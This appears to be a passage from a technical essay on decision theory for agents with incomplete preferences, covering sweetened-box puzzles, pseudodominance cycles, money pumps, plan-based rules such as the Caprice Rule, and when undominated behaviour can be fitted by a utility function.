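You would love voucher B together with a suit, since you could then dress comfortably most of the time and still impress your bosses. You should therefore take the left-hand box. But if you consider the vouchers, the suit and the dollar separately, each box gives you an even chance of each voucher and an even chance of a suit, and only the right-hand box has the dollar.

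This is a good objection to adding up the values of an outcome's ingredients. It doesn't affect the comparison of expected utilities, because a utility function scores whole outcomes and can give voucher B with a suit a very high score. In Hare's case the right-hand box has the higher expected utility on both functions, and we don't have to value the dollar separately from the item it comes with to show this.

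Bales and colleagues add that prospectism requires you to take the dollar only when the probabilities are perfectly balanced. Suppose a die decides where the items go, and the right-hand box holds A+ only if the die lands on six. Prospectism then permits either box, although in the one-box game you should take the dollar however the die is loaded. This is less odd than it sounds, because the right-hand box now probably holds an album and the left-hand box an egg. Exact balance matters only if we count every possible completion, including those that assign A and B vastly different utilities. With only the two functions of the running example, the right-hand box still wins if its chance of holding A+ is anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent.

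### The case for ignoring how states line up

Francis and Gustafsson argue directly that if a rational agent may have preference gaps at all, it must take the sweetened box. They first challenge deferentialism, the claim that you may defer to your better-informed self. Suppose one gamble gives A+ if a fair coin lands heads and A if it lands tails, and another does the reverse. You know that once you see how the coin lands, you will prefer the gamble that gave A+. But you should be indifferent now. So you may not always adopt the attitude you know you will have, and a defender of deferentialism has to explain why you may do so when that attitude is a lack of preference.

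A second defence of taking either box is that only outcomes matter, and you know that the sweetened box won't give you an outcome you prefer to the other box's. Francis and Gustafsson reply that preferences between outcomes rest on more specific considerations. Someone may have no overall preference between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. If a coin decides which career goes with which option, and one option always adds a dollar to the salary, the two options are equally good for fulfilment, and the one with the extra dollar is better for income.

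Their main argument assumes that preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy the sure-thing principle, by which an agent can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. They call an agent coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if it doesn't care which it gets on heads and which on tails. It would be strange not to be coin-flip indifferent between an apple and poison, or between an orange and poison, because the fruit is better in every way. The following gambles, over three equally likely states, extend coin-flip indifference to the apple and the orange.

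| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

1. G1 and G2 differ only in where the apple and the poison go, so the agent is indifferent between them.
2. G2 and G3 differ only in where the orange and the poison go, so it is indifferent between those too.
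3. G3 and G4 again differ only in where the apple and the poison go.
4. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between G1 and G4. These have the same outcome in state 3, so we can ignore that state, and what remains is a swap of the apple and the orange.

The agent is therefore coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if it can't compare them. By the same reasoning, Hare's left-hand box is as good as a gamble with A and B swapped. The right-hand box gives the same prize as that gamble plus a dollar in every state, so it is better than the gamble and, by transitivity, better than the left-hand box.

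Rejecting this conclusion means giving up transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or indifference about which side of a fair coin yields an apple and which yields poison. Each seems more secure than the claim that you may leave the dollar. The argument also doesn't assume a way of comparing apples with oranges, since knowing that each is better than poison doesn't tell us how much better.

### A better lottery with no better outcome

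In the last row of the table, the agent strictly prefers the coin toss between A and B to C, but it prefers neither A nor B to C. This violates what *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* calls Negative Dominance, the axiom that an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only if it strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Complete preferences satisfy this axiom. The paper proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence if preferences are incomplete and the range of outcomes is rich enough.

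*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2024) develops the problem for agents whose preferences are incomplete because they care about several things. Suppose an agent values marbles and matchsticks but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. A coin toss will either give it four marbles and take away two matchsticks, or give it four matchsticks and take away two marbles. On average it gains one of each, but it may have no preference between either result and not playing. Lederman asks whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences must be complete, and develops a new theory of choice for incomplete preferences. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) turns a similar conflict into a general argument against incomparable values. It shows that if values are incomparable, a weak form of Negative Dominance conflicts with the principle that a lottery is better if it gives some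 people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They compare a job offering $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday with an even chance of $100,000 and 55 days or $200,000 and 5 days. If you value money and holidays linearly, you will presumably prefer the fixed package, since the gamble averages only $150,000 and 30 days. You may do so without preferring the fixed package to either package the gamble could yield.

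This seems right for agents that average each of their utility functions separately. Still, the conflict shows that an agent with gaps has to give up either Independence or Negative Dominance when outcomes are uncertain. Giving up Negative Dominance doesn't lead the agent to pursue dominated strategies. The agent turns down C for a lottery that every one of its utility functions ranks higher, and however the coin lands, it doesn't disprefer the outcome to C.

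### Pseudodominance leads in a circle

The third row of the table is the only one where pseudodominance applies without any other kind of dominance. One option gives A+ whichever way the coin lands, and the other gives A on heads and B on tails. Bales and colleagues use a case like this to support a stronger principle than Competitiveness. They think you must take A+, and that the best explanation is a requirement to choose an option that is never worse and sometimes better.

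But taking A+ costs the agent its chance of B. The expected scores are (11, 1) and (5, 5), so the second function favours the gamble. To treat the gap on tails as a tie is to ignore this. If we do so consistently, we get a cycle. Take three lotteries over three equally likely states:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | A+ |
| Y | A+ | A | B |
| Z | B | A+ | A |

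The agent prefers Y's outcome to X's in state 1, Z's to Y's in state 2, and X's to Z's in state 3. In each comparison, there are gaps between the outcomes in the other two states. So Y pseudodominates X, Z pseudodominates Y, and X pseudodominates Z, even though all three lotteries give the same one-in-three chances of A, A+ and B. Francis and Gustafsson use a cycle of this kind to argue that we can't treat a state as neutral merely because the agent prefers neither outcome in it.

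An agent that always preferred the pseudodominating lottery would be easy to exploit. If it held X, it would pay a cent for Y, another for Z and another to get X back, because such small payments don't close the gaps or cancel the extra dollar. Like Yudkowsky's taxi passenger, it would pay to end up where it started. It would be perverse to use this criterion to show that agents with gaps pursue dominated strategies, because following it would make them exploitable.

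Bales and colleagues partly avoid this by applying their stronger principle only when some available actions are competitive and others aren't. In that case, you must choose a competitive one. When all three lotteries are available, none is competitive, so the principle doesn't apply. But when only two are available, it still requires you to choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z.

### The cost of never swapping

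Hare's boxes involve a single choice made in ignorance. The same loss can arise from two choices that the agent would make with full information. Suppose a fair coin decides what the agent starts with. If it starts with A, it may swap it for B+. If it starts with B, it may swap it for A+. There are four policies:

| Policy | Possible results, equally likely | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Never swap | A or B | (5, 5) |
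| Swap A only | B+ or B | (0.5, 10.5) |
| Swap B only | A or A+ | (10.5, 0.5) |
| Always swap | B+ or A+ | (6, 6) |

Always swapping is better than never swapping on both functions, and it also stochastically dominates never swapping. But we can't find the mistake in never swapping if we look only at the choice the agent faces after the coin has landed. The agent has a gap between A and B+ and another between B and A+, so refusing either swap never leaves it with an outcome that it disprefers to the one it turned down.

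An agent that follows the status-quo rule will never swap. It avoids dominated outcomes in this tree if we judge it one run at a time, but not if we judge its whole policy. Repeating the game shows why it is better to judge the policy. If the agent plays 100 times and its scores add up, always swapping beats never swapping on both functions when the agent starts with A between 46 and 54 times, and is at least as good on both when it starts with A 45 or 55 times. The chance of starting with A between 45 and 55 times is about 73 per cent. Over 1,000 rounds, the corresponding chance is above 99 per cent. So the agent will almost certainly end up with a worse collection of eggs, albums and dollars than if it had always swapped, even though no single round shows a loss.

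Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* discusses Brian Hedden's *holiday puzzle*, in which the agent controls where the money goes. On Monday you put $50 in either a box with tickets for a safari or a box with tickets for a scuba-diving trip, and on Tuesday you take one of the boxes. If you put the money with the safari tickets and then take the scuba trip, you could have had the same trip and $50. That plan is dominated even without a criterion for comparing lotteries, because each plan has a certain outcome. In Hare's case, chance decides where the money goes, and no plan can guarantee you the same item with a dollar added.

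### An offer that may never come

Wentworth objected to the Caprice Rule because real agents don't usually know which trades will become available. He and Thornley discussed this in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's article about pizza. Suppose the agent holds A and can swap it for B. If it swaps, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will then be offered A+ for B, and otherwise it will keep B. Thornley answered that the agent should predict what it would do if the offer came. If it would accept A+ with probability p, then taking B amounts to a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise. The agent can compare that lottery with A. If it strictly prefers one, it chooses that one, and if not, neither choice is a dominated strategy.

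Another commenter replied that keeping A must be a dominated strategy, because the agent ends up with A when it could have had A+ if the offer would have come, and with something it can't compare with what it would have had if not. This is pseudodominance. In the running example, an agent that takes B and accepts any later offer gets A+ or B with equal probability, which scores (5.5, 5.5). Keeping A scores (10, 0), which is much higher on the first function, so the agent has a good reason to keep it. Similarly, someone who can't choose between accountancy and music needn't give up a secure job as an accountant for a gamble that will probably make them a musician, just because it might instead lead to the same accountancy job with an extra dollar.

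The commenter also thought that Thornley had merely moved the problem by inventing preferences about lotteries. If those preferences can be anything, the agent's preferences over final outcomes don't constrain what it does before reaching one. This objection has some merit, but Thornley assumed that preferences between lotteries depend only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and he thought advanced agents would plausibly respect statewise dominance. Even under stronger requirements, such as stochastic dominance or agreement of all expected utilities, the agent may still keep A.

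When Thornley objected that pseudodominance produces cycles, the commenter suspected him of changing the states between comparisons. The table of X, Y and Z keeps the states fixed, and Thornley's own example can do the same with only two states. The lottery (B−, A+) gives B− in state 1 and A+ in state 2, and the lottery (A−, B+) gives A− in state 1 and B+ in state 2. Each option in this list then pseudodominates the next: B for certain, (B−, A+), A for certain, (A−, B+), and B for certain again.

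### Randomising one step at a time

The tree with the uncertain offer can trap agents with gaps in their preferences, though the trap isn't the decision to keep A. Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever its preferences don't settle a choice. It keeps A half the time and takes B the other half. If it takes B and is then offered A+, it accepts half the time. The trap shows up when we compare this agent with one that takes B three-quarters of the time and always accepts A+.

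| Plan | A | A+ | B | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at each step | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | (6.375, 3.875) |
| Take B with probability 0.75, then accept any offer | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | (6.625, 4.125) |

The chance of B is the same in both rows, and a quarter of the probability moves from A to A+. The coin-tossing plan is therefore worse by stochastic dominance and on both utility functions. It isn't worse by statewise dominance, because if no offer comes, the better plan yields B more often and A less often, and the agent has a preferential gap between the two.

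Each of the agent's choices seems harmless, and so do the three plans that involve no randomising:

- keep A, which scores (10, 0);
- take B and accept A+ if the offer comes, which scores (5.5, 5.5);
- take B and refuse the offer, which scores (0, 10).

None of these plans is worse than another on both functions. But an even mixture of the plan of keeping A and the plan of refusing A+ scores (5, 5), which is lower on both functions than the plan that scores (5.5, 5.5).

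This matters for the Caprice Rule, which lets the agent choose freely among undominated plans. If "freely" means picking one of the three plans at random, the overall lottery scores about (5.17, 5.17), and the agent would do better to take B and accept any offer every time. It can fix this by counting randomised plans among the available plans and discarding the dominated ones. It may then keep A sometimes and take B sometimes, provided that it always accepts A+. Or it may always take B and sometimes refuse A+. So it can still vary its choices, but it has to coordinate them. (Whether it would do better to complete its preferences by signing a contract in advance is a separate question.)

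### Petersen's results with chance

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen extends his results on Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) to trees with chance events. Following a theorem by Richard Bradley, he represents an agent's state of mind as a set of pairs, each with a probability function and a desirability function. He then simplifies by giving the agent precise beliefs, so only the desirability functions vary. One plan is better than another when its expected desirability is at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. He also assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree.

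Proposition 3 extends Proposition 2 to these trees, so a naive agent using DSM still never has to revise its judgement of a plan. The proposition requires plan-independent probabilities, meaning that the probability of an event can't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Most ordinary cases meet this condition. For example, the next trade offer doesn't usually depend on what the agent secretly intends to do with it. Petersen points out that naive agents with complete preferences need the same restriction, because they only look forward.

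Proposition 6 removes the restriction for sophisticated agents that use DSM and backward induction with splitting. It therefore covers cases like Sequential Transparent Newcomb, devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus, in which how likely the agent is to see something depends on how it plans to respond to it. According to Petersen, gaps in the agent's preferences don't stop it from taking its opportunities even in these cases.

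These results are substantial, but they depend heavily on the agent carrying out a whole plan, as the policy of never swapping shows. Before the coin lands, "keep A, but swap B for A+" and "keep B, but swap A for B+" are both acceptable plans. Whichever item the agent starts with, keeping it is therefore part of a plan that its earlier self found acceptable. But an agent that always keeps its item combines half of one plan with half of the other, and the combination scores only (5, 5). The consistency in Proposition 3, as Petersen describes it informally, doesn't by itself rule this out.

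The agent can avoid the problem by choosing one of the acceptable plans before the coin lands and following it afterwards. This never requires it to act against a strict preference, because it has a preferential gap between the items in each swap. The same remedy worked in the souring tree, but here the agent must also take account of what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

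## Testing whether one utility function fits the behaviour

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies by picking an acceptable plan and carrying it out. A defender of the coherence argument can accept this but reply that the agent will still behave as if it were maximising some utility function. This is true of only some kinds of behaviour. To fit the behaviour, a utility function must assign numbers to final outcomes, respect the agent's strict preferences and indifferences between those outcomes, and score what the agent chose at least as high as everything else it could have chosen. A lottery's score is the expected score of its outcomes.

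### One run through a known tree

Suppose a decision tree involves no chance, the agent knows the whole tree, and the agent ends up with an undominated outcome x. Then some completion of the agent's preferences ranks x highest among the outcomes that were available.

1. The agent strictly prefers no available outcome to x, so for each alternative it either weakly prefers x or has a gap.
2. Rank x above every alternative from which a gap separates it, and fill the remaining gaps in any consistent way.

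Step 2 could go wrong only if the agent weakly preferred one of those alternatives to x, but in that case there would be no gap. If there are finitely many outcomes, a fitting utility function always exists, because we can number the ranks of the completion and use those numbers as utilities.

The reverse also holds. A completion keeps the agent's strict preferences, so it never ranks a dominated outcome first. In the souring tree, where the agent can end up with A, B or A−, its preferences have five completions. A is first or joint first in four of them, B in two and A− in none.

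For a single run of this kind, the coherence argument's conclusion is true but not very informative. Saying that the agent acts as if it maximised a utility function means only that it didn't end up with a dominated outcome. We found the function by looking at where the agent finished, and two agents with the same preferences may need different functions because one took the egg and the other took the album.

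The proof also covers only the path the agent takes. Suppose the agent can take B+ immediately or move on to one of two choices, the first between A and B and the second between A+ and B. It takes B+, which is undominated. If it had moved on, it would have taken A in the first choice and B in the second. No utility function fits this whole plan, because those two choices repeat the pattern in the three-line proof. Someone who watches the agent take B+ won't notice the problem, but it matters if the agent ever arrives by accident at a choice it had planned to avoid.

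### Plans with chance events

When plans lead to lotteries, we need the agent's preferences between lotteries as well. Suppose a set of utility functions represents those preferences, as in the multi-utility theorem. A plan is dominated if another plan scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. If the agent can randomise over its plans, every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the functions.

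With two utility functions, we can plot each plan as a point whose coordinates are its expected scores under the two functions. A mixture of two plans lies on the straight line between their points, so the available points fill a convex shape, one without dents. Let x be the point of an undominated plan.

1. Shade the region of points that beat x on both functions. The shape of available points doesn't overlap with it.
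2. Since both areas are convex, some straight line separates them, and that line passes through x. (In more dimensions the line becomes a hyperplane, and the result is the separating hyperplane theorem.)
3. An arrow at right angles to the line, pointing towards the shaded region, has no negative component. If it had one, we could cross the line by travelling far enough inside the region.
4. Scale the arrow's components so that they add up to one, and call them w and 1 − w. No available plan scores higher than x on w times the first function plus 1 − w times the second.

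A weighted sum of utility functions is a utility function, so the agent's plan maximises expected utility. This has the same geometry as the complete class theorem, with the agent's utility functions in place of the states of the world.

In the tree with the uncertain offer, the agent holds A and can swap it for B, after which there is a 50 per cent chance that it can swap B for A+. If the first function has weight w, the agent's three plans that involve no randomising score 10w, 5.5 and 10(1 − w).

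| Plan | Expected scores | Weights on the first function at which it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | (10, 0) | 0.55 or more |
| Take B and accept A+ if the offer comes | (5.5, 5.5) | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Take B and refuse A+ | (0, 10) | 0.45 or less |

The same weights must fit the agent's choices at every point it has some chance of reaching. If they didn't fit at one of these points, the agent could raise the weighted sum by choosing differently there. The weights don't restrict what the agent would do at points it has no chance of reaching, so the example with B+ is still valid.

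If a weight is zero, a dominated plan can tie with the plan that dominates it, as A does with the lottery that scores (10, 2). In a finite tree with finitely many utility functions, we can always avoid zero weights, because the shape then has flat sides and corners, and every undominated point on it maximises the weighted sum for some weights that are all positive. If the agent has a continuous range of plans, the edge of the shape may be curved, and an undominated plan at the end of the curve may then maximise the weighted sum only when one of the weights is zero.

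The argument is more complicated when the gaps in an agent's preferences come from its beliefs as well as its tastes. Suppose an agent's set contains two pairs of a probability and a utility. One pair gives rain a probability of 20 per cent and a certain painting a utility of 0.2, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The other gives rain 80 per cent and the painting 0.8. The average of the two expected-utility functions gives rain a probability of 50 per cent. It also values the painting at 0.68 if it rains and 0.32 if it stays dry, although neither pair makes the painting's value depend on the weather. Nau warns that sets of probability and utility pairs are typically not convex, and become convex only if utility can depend on the state of the world. So the geometric argument still gives a function for this agent, but that function may describe someone with rather strange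 tastes.

### When the agent cannot mix its options

If an agent can't randomise between plans, the set of available points may not be convex, so an undominated plan may not maximise any weighted sum. For example, neither A nor B dominates C, at (4, 4), but every weighted sum ranks at least one of them above C.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that excludes such options. He called an option E-admissible if it maximises expected utility under at least one of the probability and utility functions that the agent regards as permissible. If we count every weighted average of the two functions as permissible, C fails the test. Ties aside, the difference from maximality lies in the order of the questions:

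- C is **maximal** if, for each rival, some function scores C higher than that rival.
- C is **E-admissible** if some function scores C higher than all its rivals at once.

The second function scores C above A, and the first scores C above B. No weighted average of them does both.

This is compatible with the two-line proof, by which some completion puts C first. For example, we could give C a utility of 11 and A and B 10 each. But any function that scores C at least as high as both A and B also scores it at least as high as a coin toss between them, and the agent strictly prefers the toss, at (5, 5), to C. Functions that put C first can therefore match all the agent's preferences between the three outcomes, but not its preferences between lotteries. An observer who only saw the agent choose from A, B and C could not rule these functions out.

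C is a counterexample to the claim that an agent must maximise some weighted sum of its own utility functions to avoid dominated options. However, it works only if the agent cannot randomise. Any agent with a random number generator can toss the coin itself, and C is dominated once the toss is an option.

### Choices from separate menus

A function that fits one choice may fail to fit the next. Suppose an agent takes A when it could have had B+, and on another occasion takes B when it could have had A+. A fitting function would need

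u(A) ≥ u(B+) > u(B) ≥ u(A+) > u(A),

which would put A above itself. Yet the agent has a gap between the two items on each menu, so neither choice goes against its preferences.

If the agent foresaw both menus and keeps both items, its pattern of choices is dominated. It ends up with an egg and an album when it could have had an egg, an album and two more dollars. The scores add up to (10, 10) for the pair it chose and (12, 12) for the pair it turned down, though the sums aren't needed, because it would have had the same two items either way and it likes money. The other two pairs are undominated. Taking A and then A+ scores (21, 1), and taking B+ and then B scores (1, 21). Each of those two pairs, like the pair with both dollars, has the highest weighted total under some weights. So once the agent rules out the dominated pair, whichever remaining pair it picks, some utility function fits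 the choice.

If the second item replaces the first, only the second choice affects the outcome. Taking B is then undominated, and a utility function that ranks B first fits the behaviour.

The difficult case is an agent that keeps both items but didn't know about the second menu when it chose from the first. It ends up two dollars worse off than an agent that used the summed scores both times, which would have taken B+ and A+. But each time, the first agent compared all the plans it knew about and never picked a dominated one. No utility function fits its two choices, so an agent can avoid every dominated plan it is aware of without acting as a utility maximiser.

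The never-swap policy has the same pattern, except that a coin toss, rather than a second occasion, determines whether the agent has A or B. The agent refuses B+ if it starts with A and A+ if it starts with B. This gives the same chain of inequalities, so no function of outcomes fits the policy. Whether the policy is dominated depends on the criterion. Always swapping is better by stochastic dominance and on all expected utilities. Under statewise dominance and pseudodominance, the never-swap policy isn't dominated, because the agent has a gap between what it keeps and what it refuses however the coin lands.

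Under the two state-by-state criteria, then, an agent can have an undominated policy that no single utility function fits unless its utilities depend on the coin. A function that favours eggs after heads and albums after tails would fit, for example, but using it amounts to saying that the agent's tastes change when the coin lands.

When dominance is defined by agreement of all expected utilities, the geometric argument shows that every undominated policy has a utility function that fits it, provided that the agent can randomise. The same is true for the repaired version of stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of landing in each upper set. We can treat each chance as a score, plot the lotteries and run the argument again. Each upper set then gets a weight, and an outcome's utility is the total weight of the upper sets that contain it. If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, every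 upper set that contains Y also contains X, and at least one contains X without Y, so X gets a higher utility when all the weights are positive.

That function may not be a weighted sum of the agent's own functions, because stochastic dominance is the more lenient test. For example, it doesn't require the agent to choose a coin toss between A and B over C, and a function that ranks C above both A and B satisfies it.

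People who disagree about whether avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising utility may therefore agree on all the mathematics but use different criteria. Someone who judges each state separately is right that the never-swap agent is a counterexample, and someone who judges lotteries is right that it wastes a dollar on average. Judging lotteries is more reasonable for an agent that plans ahead, because a never-swap agent that keeps repeating the game will almost certainly end up with less in total than it could have had.

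### The set of plans an agent could have chosen

So far we have required the utility function to fit what the agent did or planned to do. A stricter test would require the function's highest-scoring plans to be exactly the ones the agent's preferences permit.

In a single known tree without chance, a utility function can fit the agent's behaviour. We give all the undominated outcomes the same top score and rank the rest below them. In the souring tree, A and B tie above A−. In the sweetening tree, A+ and B tie above A. No single function fits both trees, because it would have to give A and A+ the same score as B, and the agent strictly prefers A+ to A.

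With chance involved, a single tree is enough to show that no utility function fits the behaviour. All three plans in the tree with the uncertain offer are undominated. If a function scored them equally, A and B would have the same utility, which would also be the average of the utilities of A+ and B. That average can equal B's utility only if A+ has the same utility as B. A and A+ would then have equal utility, but the agent prefers A+ to A. In the table of weights, each plan scores highest at some weight from 0 to 1, but all three never tie.

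A single choice seldom shows which of these descriptions an agent fits. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that we can read someone's preferences directly off their choices if we assume the preferences are complete, but that the problem is more complicated if we don't. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* studies the case where an observer can't choose which menus people face, which is much like observing an AI agent in ordinary use. Without completeness, testing whether people's choices maximise some preference becomes computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations.

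### What a representative constrains

A representative is a single utility function that completes an agent's preferences. We can now say how much an agent commits itself to when it acts according to one.

If the agent fixes its representative permanently, one utility function must fit every choice it makes, so it can't choose A over B+ one day and B over A+ another. Its choice between two options can vary only if they tie exactly, and even a slight improvement to one of them breaks the tie.

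An agent that picks a representative for each plan is freer. Within one tree, its choices fit a single function, and if that function keeps all its strict preferences, it ends up with an undominated result. Nothing ties the function it uses for one tree to the function it uses for the next. It may favour eggs on Monday and albums on Tuesday, provided that it didn't already have Tuesday's choices in view on Monday. (If it draws a new representative partway through a plan, it can end up with A−, as in the souring tree.)

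How much this freedom matters depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose an agent can randomise, foresees everything that might happen to it, and chooses one undominated plan for its whole life. If we judge the plan by its expected scores, a single set of weights fits every choice the agent has any chance of facing. The agent chose the plan freely, but afterwards it behaves like an agent that has permanently fixed its representative. An agent that plans only one afternoon at a time has this freedom again each afternoon.

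Once Petersen's mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer a preference from its route. In a part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen, Petersen adds that once an agent has reached the end of its decision tree, we can't use the completion that explains its route to predict what it would do in a new tree, because any further choice continues the old one. Either the agent had planned for that choice, or the choice came as a chance event of the kind that Petersen's results on uncertainty cover.

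This is a good answer to anyone who infers a preference from a prediction, but it doesn't resolve Wentworth's worry about an agent that picks a plan we dislike and then sticks to it. If all its choices belong to one decision tree, an agent with enough foresight chooses a plan only once, and its later behaviour gives us no further evidence of the gaps in its preferences.

### The dispute over "behaviourally indistinguishable"

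Thornley and a commenter argued about this in the comments on Wentworth and Lorell's article on pizza. The commenter described an agent that follows the Caprice Rule as ranking its policies by its incomplete preferences, picking at random from those to which it prefers no other, and then carrying out its pick without further thought. The commenter wrote that such an agent is immune to money pumps and behaviourally indistinguishable from an agent with complete preferences, meaning that anyone who sees one sequence of its actions and knows its model of the world can construct a utility function over outcomes that could have produced the sequence.

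Thornley answered with the example of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. He said that the Caprice Rule allows this behaviour but complete preferences don't. The commenter replied that an agent that valued A most could do the same, since no rule obliges an agent to take the shortest route to what it wants.

Who is right depends on what the agent knew. If it foresaw all three offers, it ended up with an undominated outcome, and a utility function that ranks A highest fits its behaviour. If it thought each offer was the last, the first trade requires B to score at least as high as A, and the refusal requires A to score at least as high as B+. No utility function can meet both conditions and also score B+ above B, as the agent's strict preference requires. So if the agent didn't expect the later offers, the example supports Thornley even on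 the commenter's definition.

Thornley's second example involves paying to change the odds. Suppose an agent holds a lottery with an even chance of A and B. For a cent, it can move ten percentage points of probability from B to A. On a separate occasion, it can pay a cent to move ten points from A to B+. An agent with gaps may turn down both offers. Suppose a utility function fits both refusals and is linear in money, as the running example's functions are. Then A is worth at most ten cents more than B, and B+ is worth at most ten cents more than A, so B+ is worth at most twenty cents more than B. But B+ is worth a dollar more than B, so no such function fits both refusals.

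Refusing both offers distinguishes the agent from every utility maximiser, but it can mean giving up money on average. If the agent could accept both offers together, it would pay two cents to turn a 10 per cent chance of B into a 10 per cent chance of B+, which is worth ten cents on average. Refusing both is then dominated on all its utility functions. The same holds if the agent knows in advance that a coin toss will decide which offer it gets, since planning to accept either one would cost one cent and gain five on average. The agent can refuse both without pursuing a dominated strategy if each offer arrives unforeseen, or if we judge its refusals only state by state.

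### Whether a policy is a change of preference

Other critics argued that an agent that avoids money pumps by following a rule has acquired new preferences. One asked how adopting a policy of always choosing B over A− differs from coming to prefer B to A−. Thornley answered that it depends on the definition of "preference". If preferring an option means reliably choosing it, the two are the same. But the definition could also require the agent to shift probability towards the option it prefers when it can, and an agent may reliably choose B without shifting probability towards it.

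The critic then asked whether someone could exploit this agent with lotteries. Suppose the agent gives up A and must then choose between two lotteries. The first gives a 90 per cent chance of B and a 10 per cent chance of A−, and scores (0.9, 8.9). The second gives an even chance of B or A−, and scores (4.5, 4.5). Neither is worse than A on both functions. But if the agent could have randomised at the start, it could have kept A 45 per cent of the time and otherwise taken the first lottery. That mixture scores about (5, 4.9), which beats the second lottery on both functions. An agent that wants to avoid dominated plans must therefore take the first lottery, so in this tree it does shift probability from A− to B, contrary to what Thornley's answer suggests.

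Comparing agents with different histories is a better way to distinguish policy from preference. An agent that has never held A is allowed to take either lottery, or to take A− over B, but it loses that permission once it has held A and given it up. If following the rule meant preferring B to A−, that preference would depend on the agent's history, and a utility function over final outcomes can't represent such a preference.

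Charlie Steiner, in a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, argued for separating how an agent represents its preferences internally from what it appears to be doing. He thought that an agent that stays consistent with its past choices looks from the outside as if it assigns equal value to whichever incomparable things it happened to consider first. Another commenter went further, saying that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so an agent that behaves like a utility maximiser is one.

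Thornley and his defenders had two replies. One is that we learn less from watching an agent than Steiner supposed. If an agent always keeps A in the souring tree, we know that it doesn't strictly prefer B or A− to A. We don't know what it would do if offered only A and B, or only A− and B, so we can't conclude that it values them equally. Thornley's own reply is that we can't treat the agent as a black box, because we need to know what its preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are between flavours, it is pursuing a dominated strategy and we might expect it to stop, but if they are between sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Anyone who uses the coherence argument to predict what the agent will do has to say which kind of preferences it has.

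### Functions over whole histories

If utility can depend on everything that happens, some utility function always fits the agent's behaviour, because it can reward whatever the agent does. Rohin Shah used this point against the coherence argument. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he reasons that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but claims that Shah misses an important connection between the two.

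AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that some utility function fits any single history of behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* extends this to a whole policy, using a function that returns 1 if a creature does what it actually does in each situation. That function fits an agent that never swaps, an agent that takes A over B+ and B over A+, and an agent that trades in a circle among three flavours of ice cream.

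A utility function over histories fits even an agent that swaps A for B and then B for A−, so it can't separate agents that pursue dominated strategies from agents that don't. This is a problem for the coherence argument. We call this agent's strategy dominated because we assume that its preferences are about eggs, albums and dollars. If the conclusion then allows a utility function over histories, the premise and the conclusion are about different things. We could use histories in both, but we would first need to know how the agent ranks them, and it might not mind getting A− after giving up A. If we use outcomes in both, the conclusion does rule out some behaviour, and some of the agents above are counterexamples to it.

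A utility function restricted to outcomes can still reflect other things the agent cares about. If an agent cares about keeping promises, for example, the descriptions of its outcomes should include whether it kept them. But we can't wait for a choice that doesn't fit the function and then add whatever detail would make it fit.

### How little the test rules out

Even where a fitting function must exist, telling an agent to avoid dominated strategies gives it little guidance. In the tree with the uncertain offer, for each weight from 0 to 1, some plan maximises the weighted sum of the agent's utility functions, and the agent can keep A, take B for good, or take B and hope for A+. Someone who advised it to maximise a weighted sum would still have to tell it which weights to use. It can't get them from the fitting function, because we can identify that function only after the agent has chosen.

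Clifton and DiGiovanni argue more generally in *Winning isn't enough* (2024) that the aim of avoiding dominated strategies doesn't give an agent much guidance about what to believe or do, so it has to rely on other principles as well. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) argues that rational agents need not have a precise probability for everything. Beliefs are closely parallel to preferences here. If an agent is unsure whether the chance of rain is 40 or 60 per cent, any bet it takes may fit some figure in that range, but that gives it no reason to treat the figure as its real estimate.

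The table gives the answer for each kind of behaviour. Except in the last row, the function must be a function of outcomes.

| Behaviour | Must some function fit if the agent avoids dominated plans? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One run in a known tree without chance | Yes | Some completion puts any undominated outcome first |
| A whole plan in such a tree, including points it never reaches | No | It takes B+, but would take A over B and B over A+ |
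| One plan with chance events, with randomising allowed, judged by all expected utilities | Yes, at every point it might reach | Every undominated plan maximises a weighted sum |
| The same without randomising | No, if the function must respect preferences between lotteries | C is undominated, but no weights select it |
| A over B+ and B over A+, both foreseen and both items kept | The pattern is dominated | It could have had the same items and two dollars more |
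| The same two choices, the second unforeseen | No | Neither choice was dominated when the agent made it |
| Never swapping, judged state by state | No | The policy is undominated and fits no function |
| Never swapping, judged by stochastic dominance or all expected utilities | The policy is dominated | Always swapping is better |
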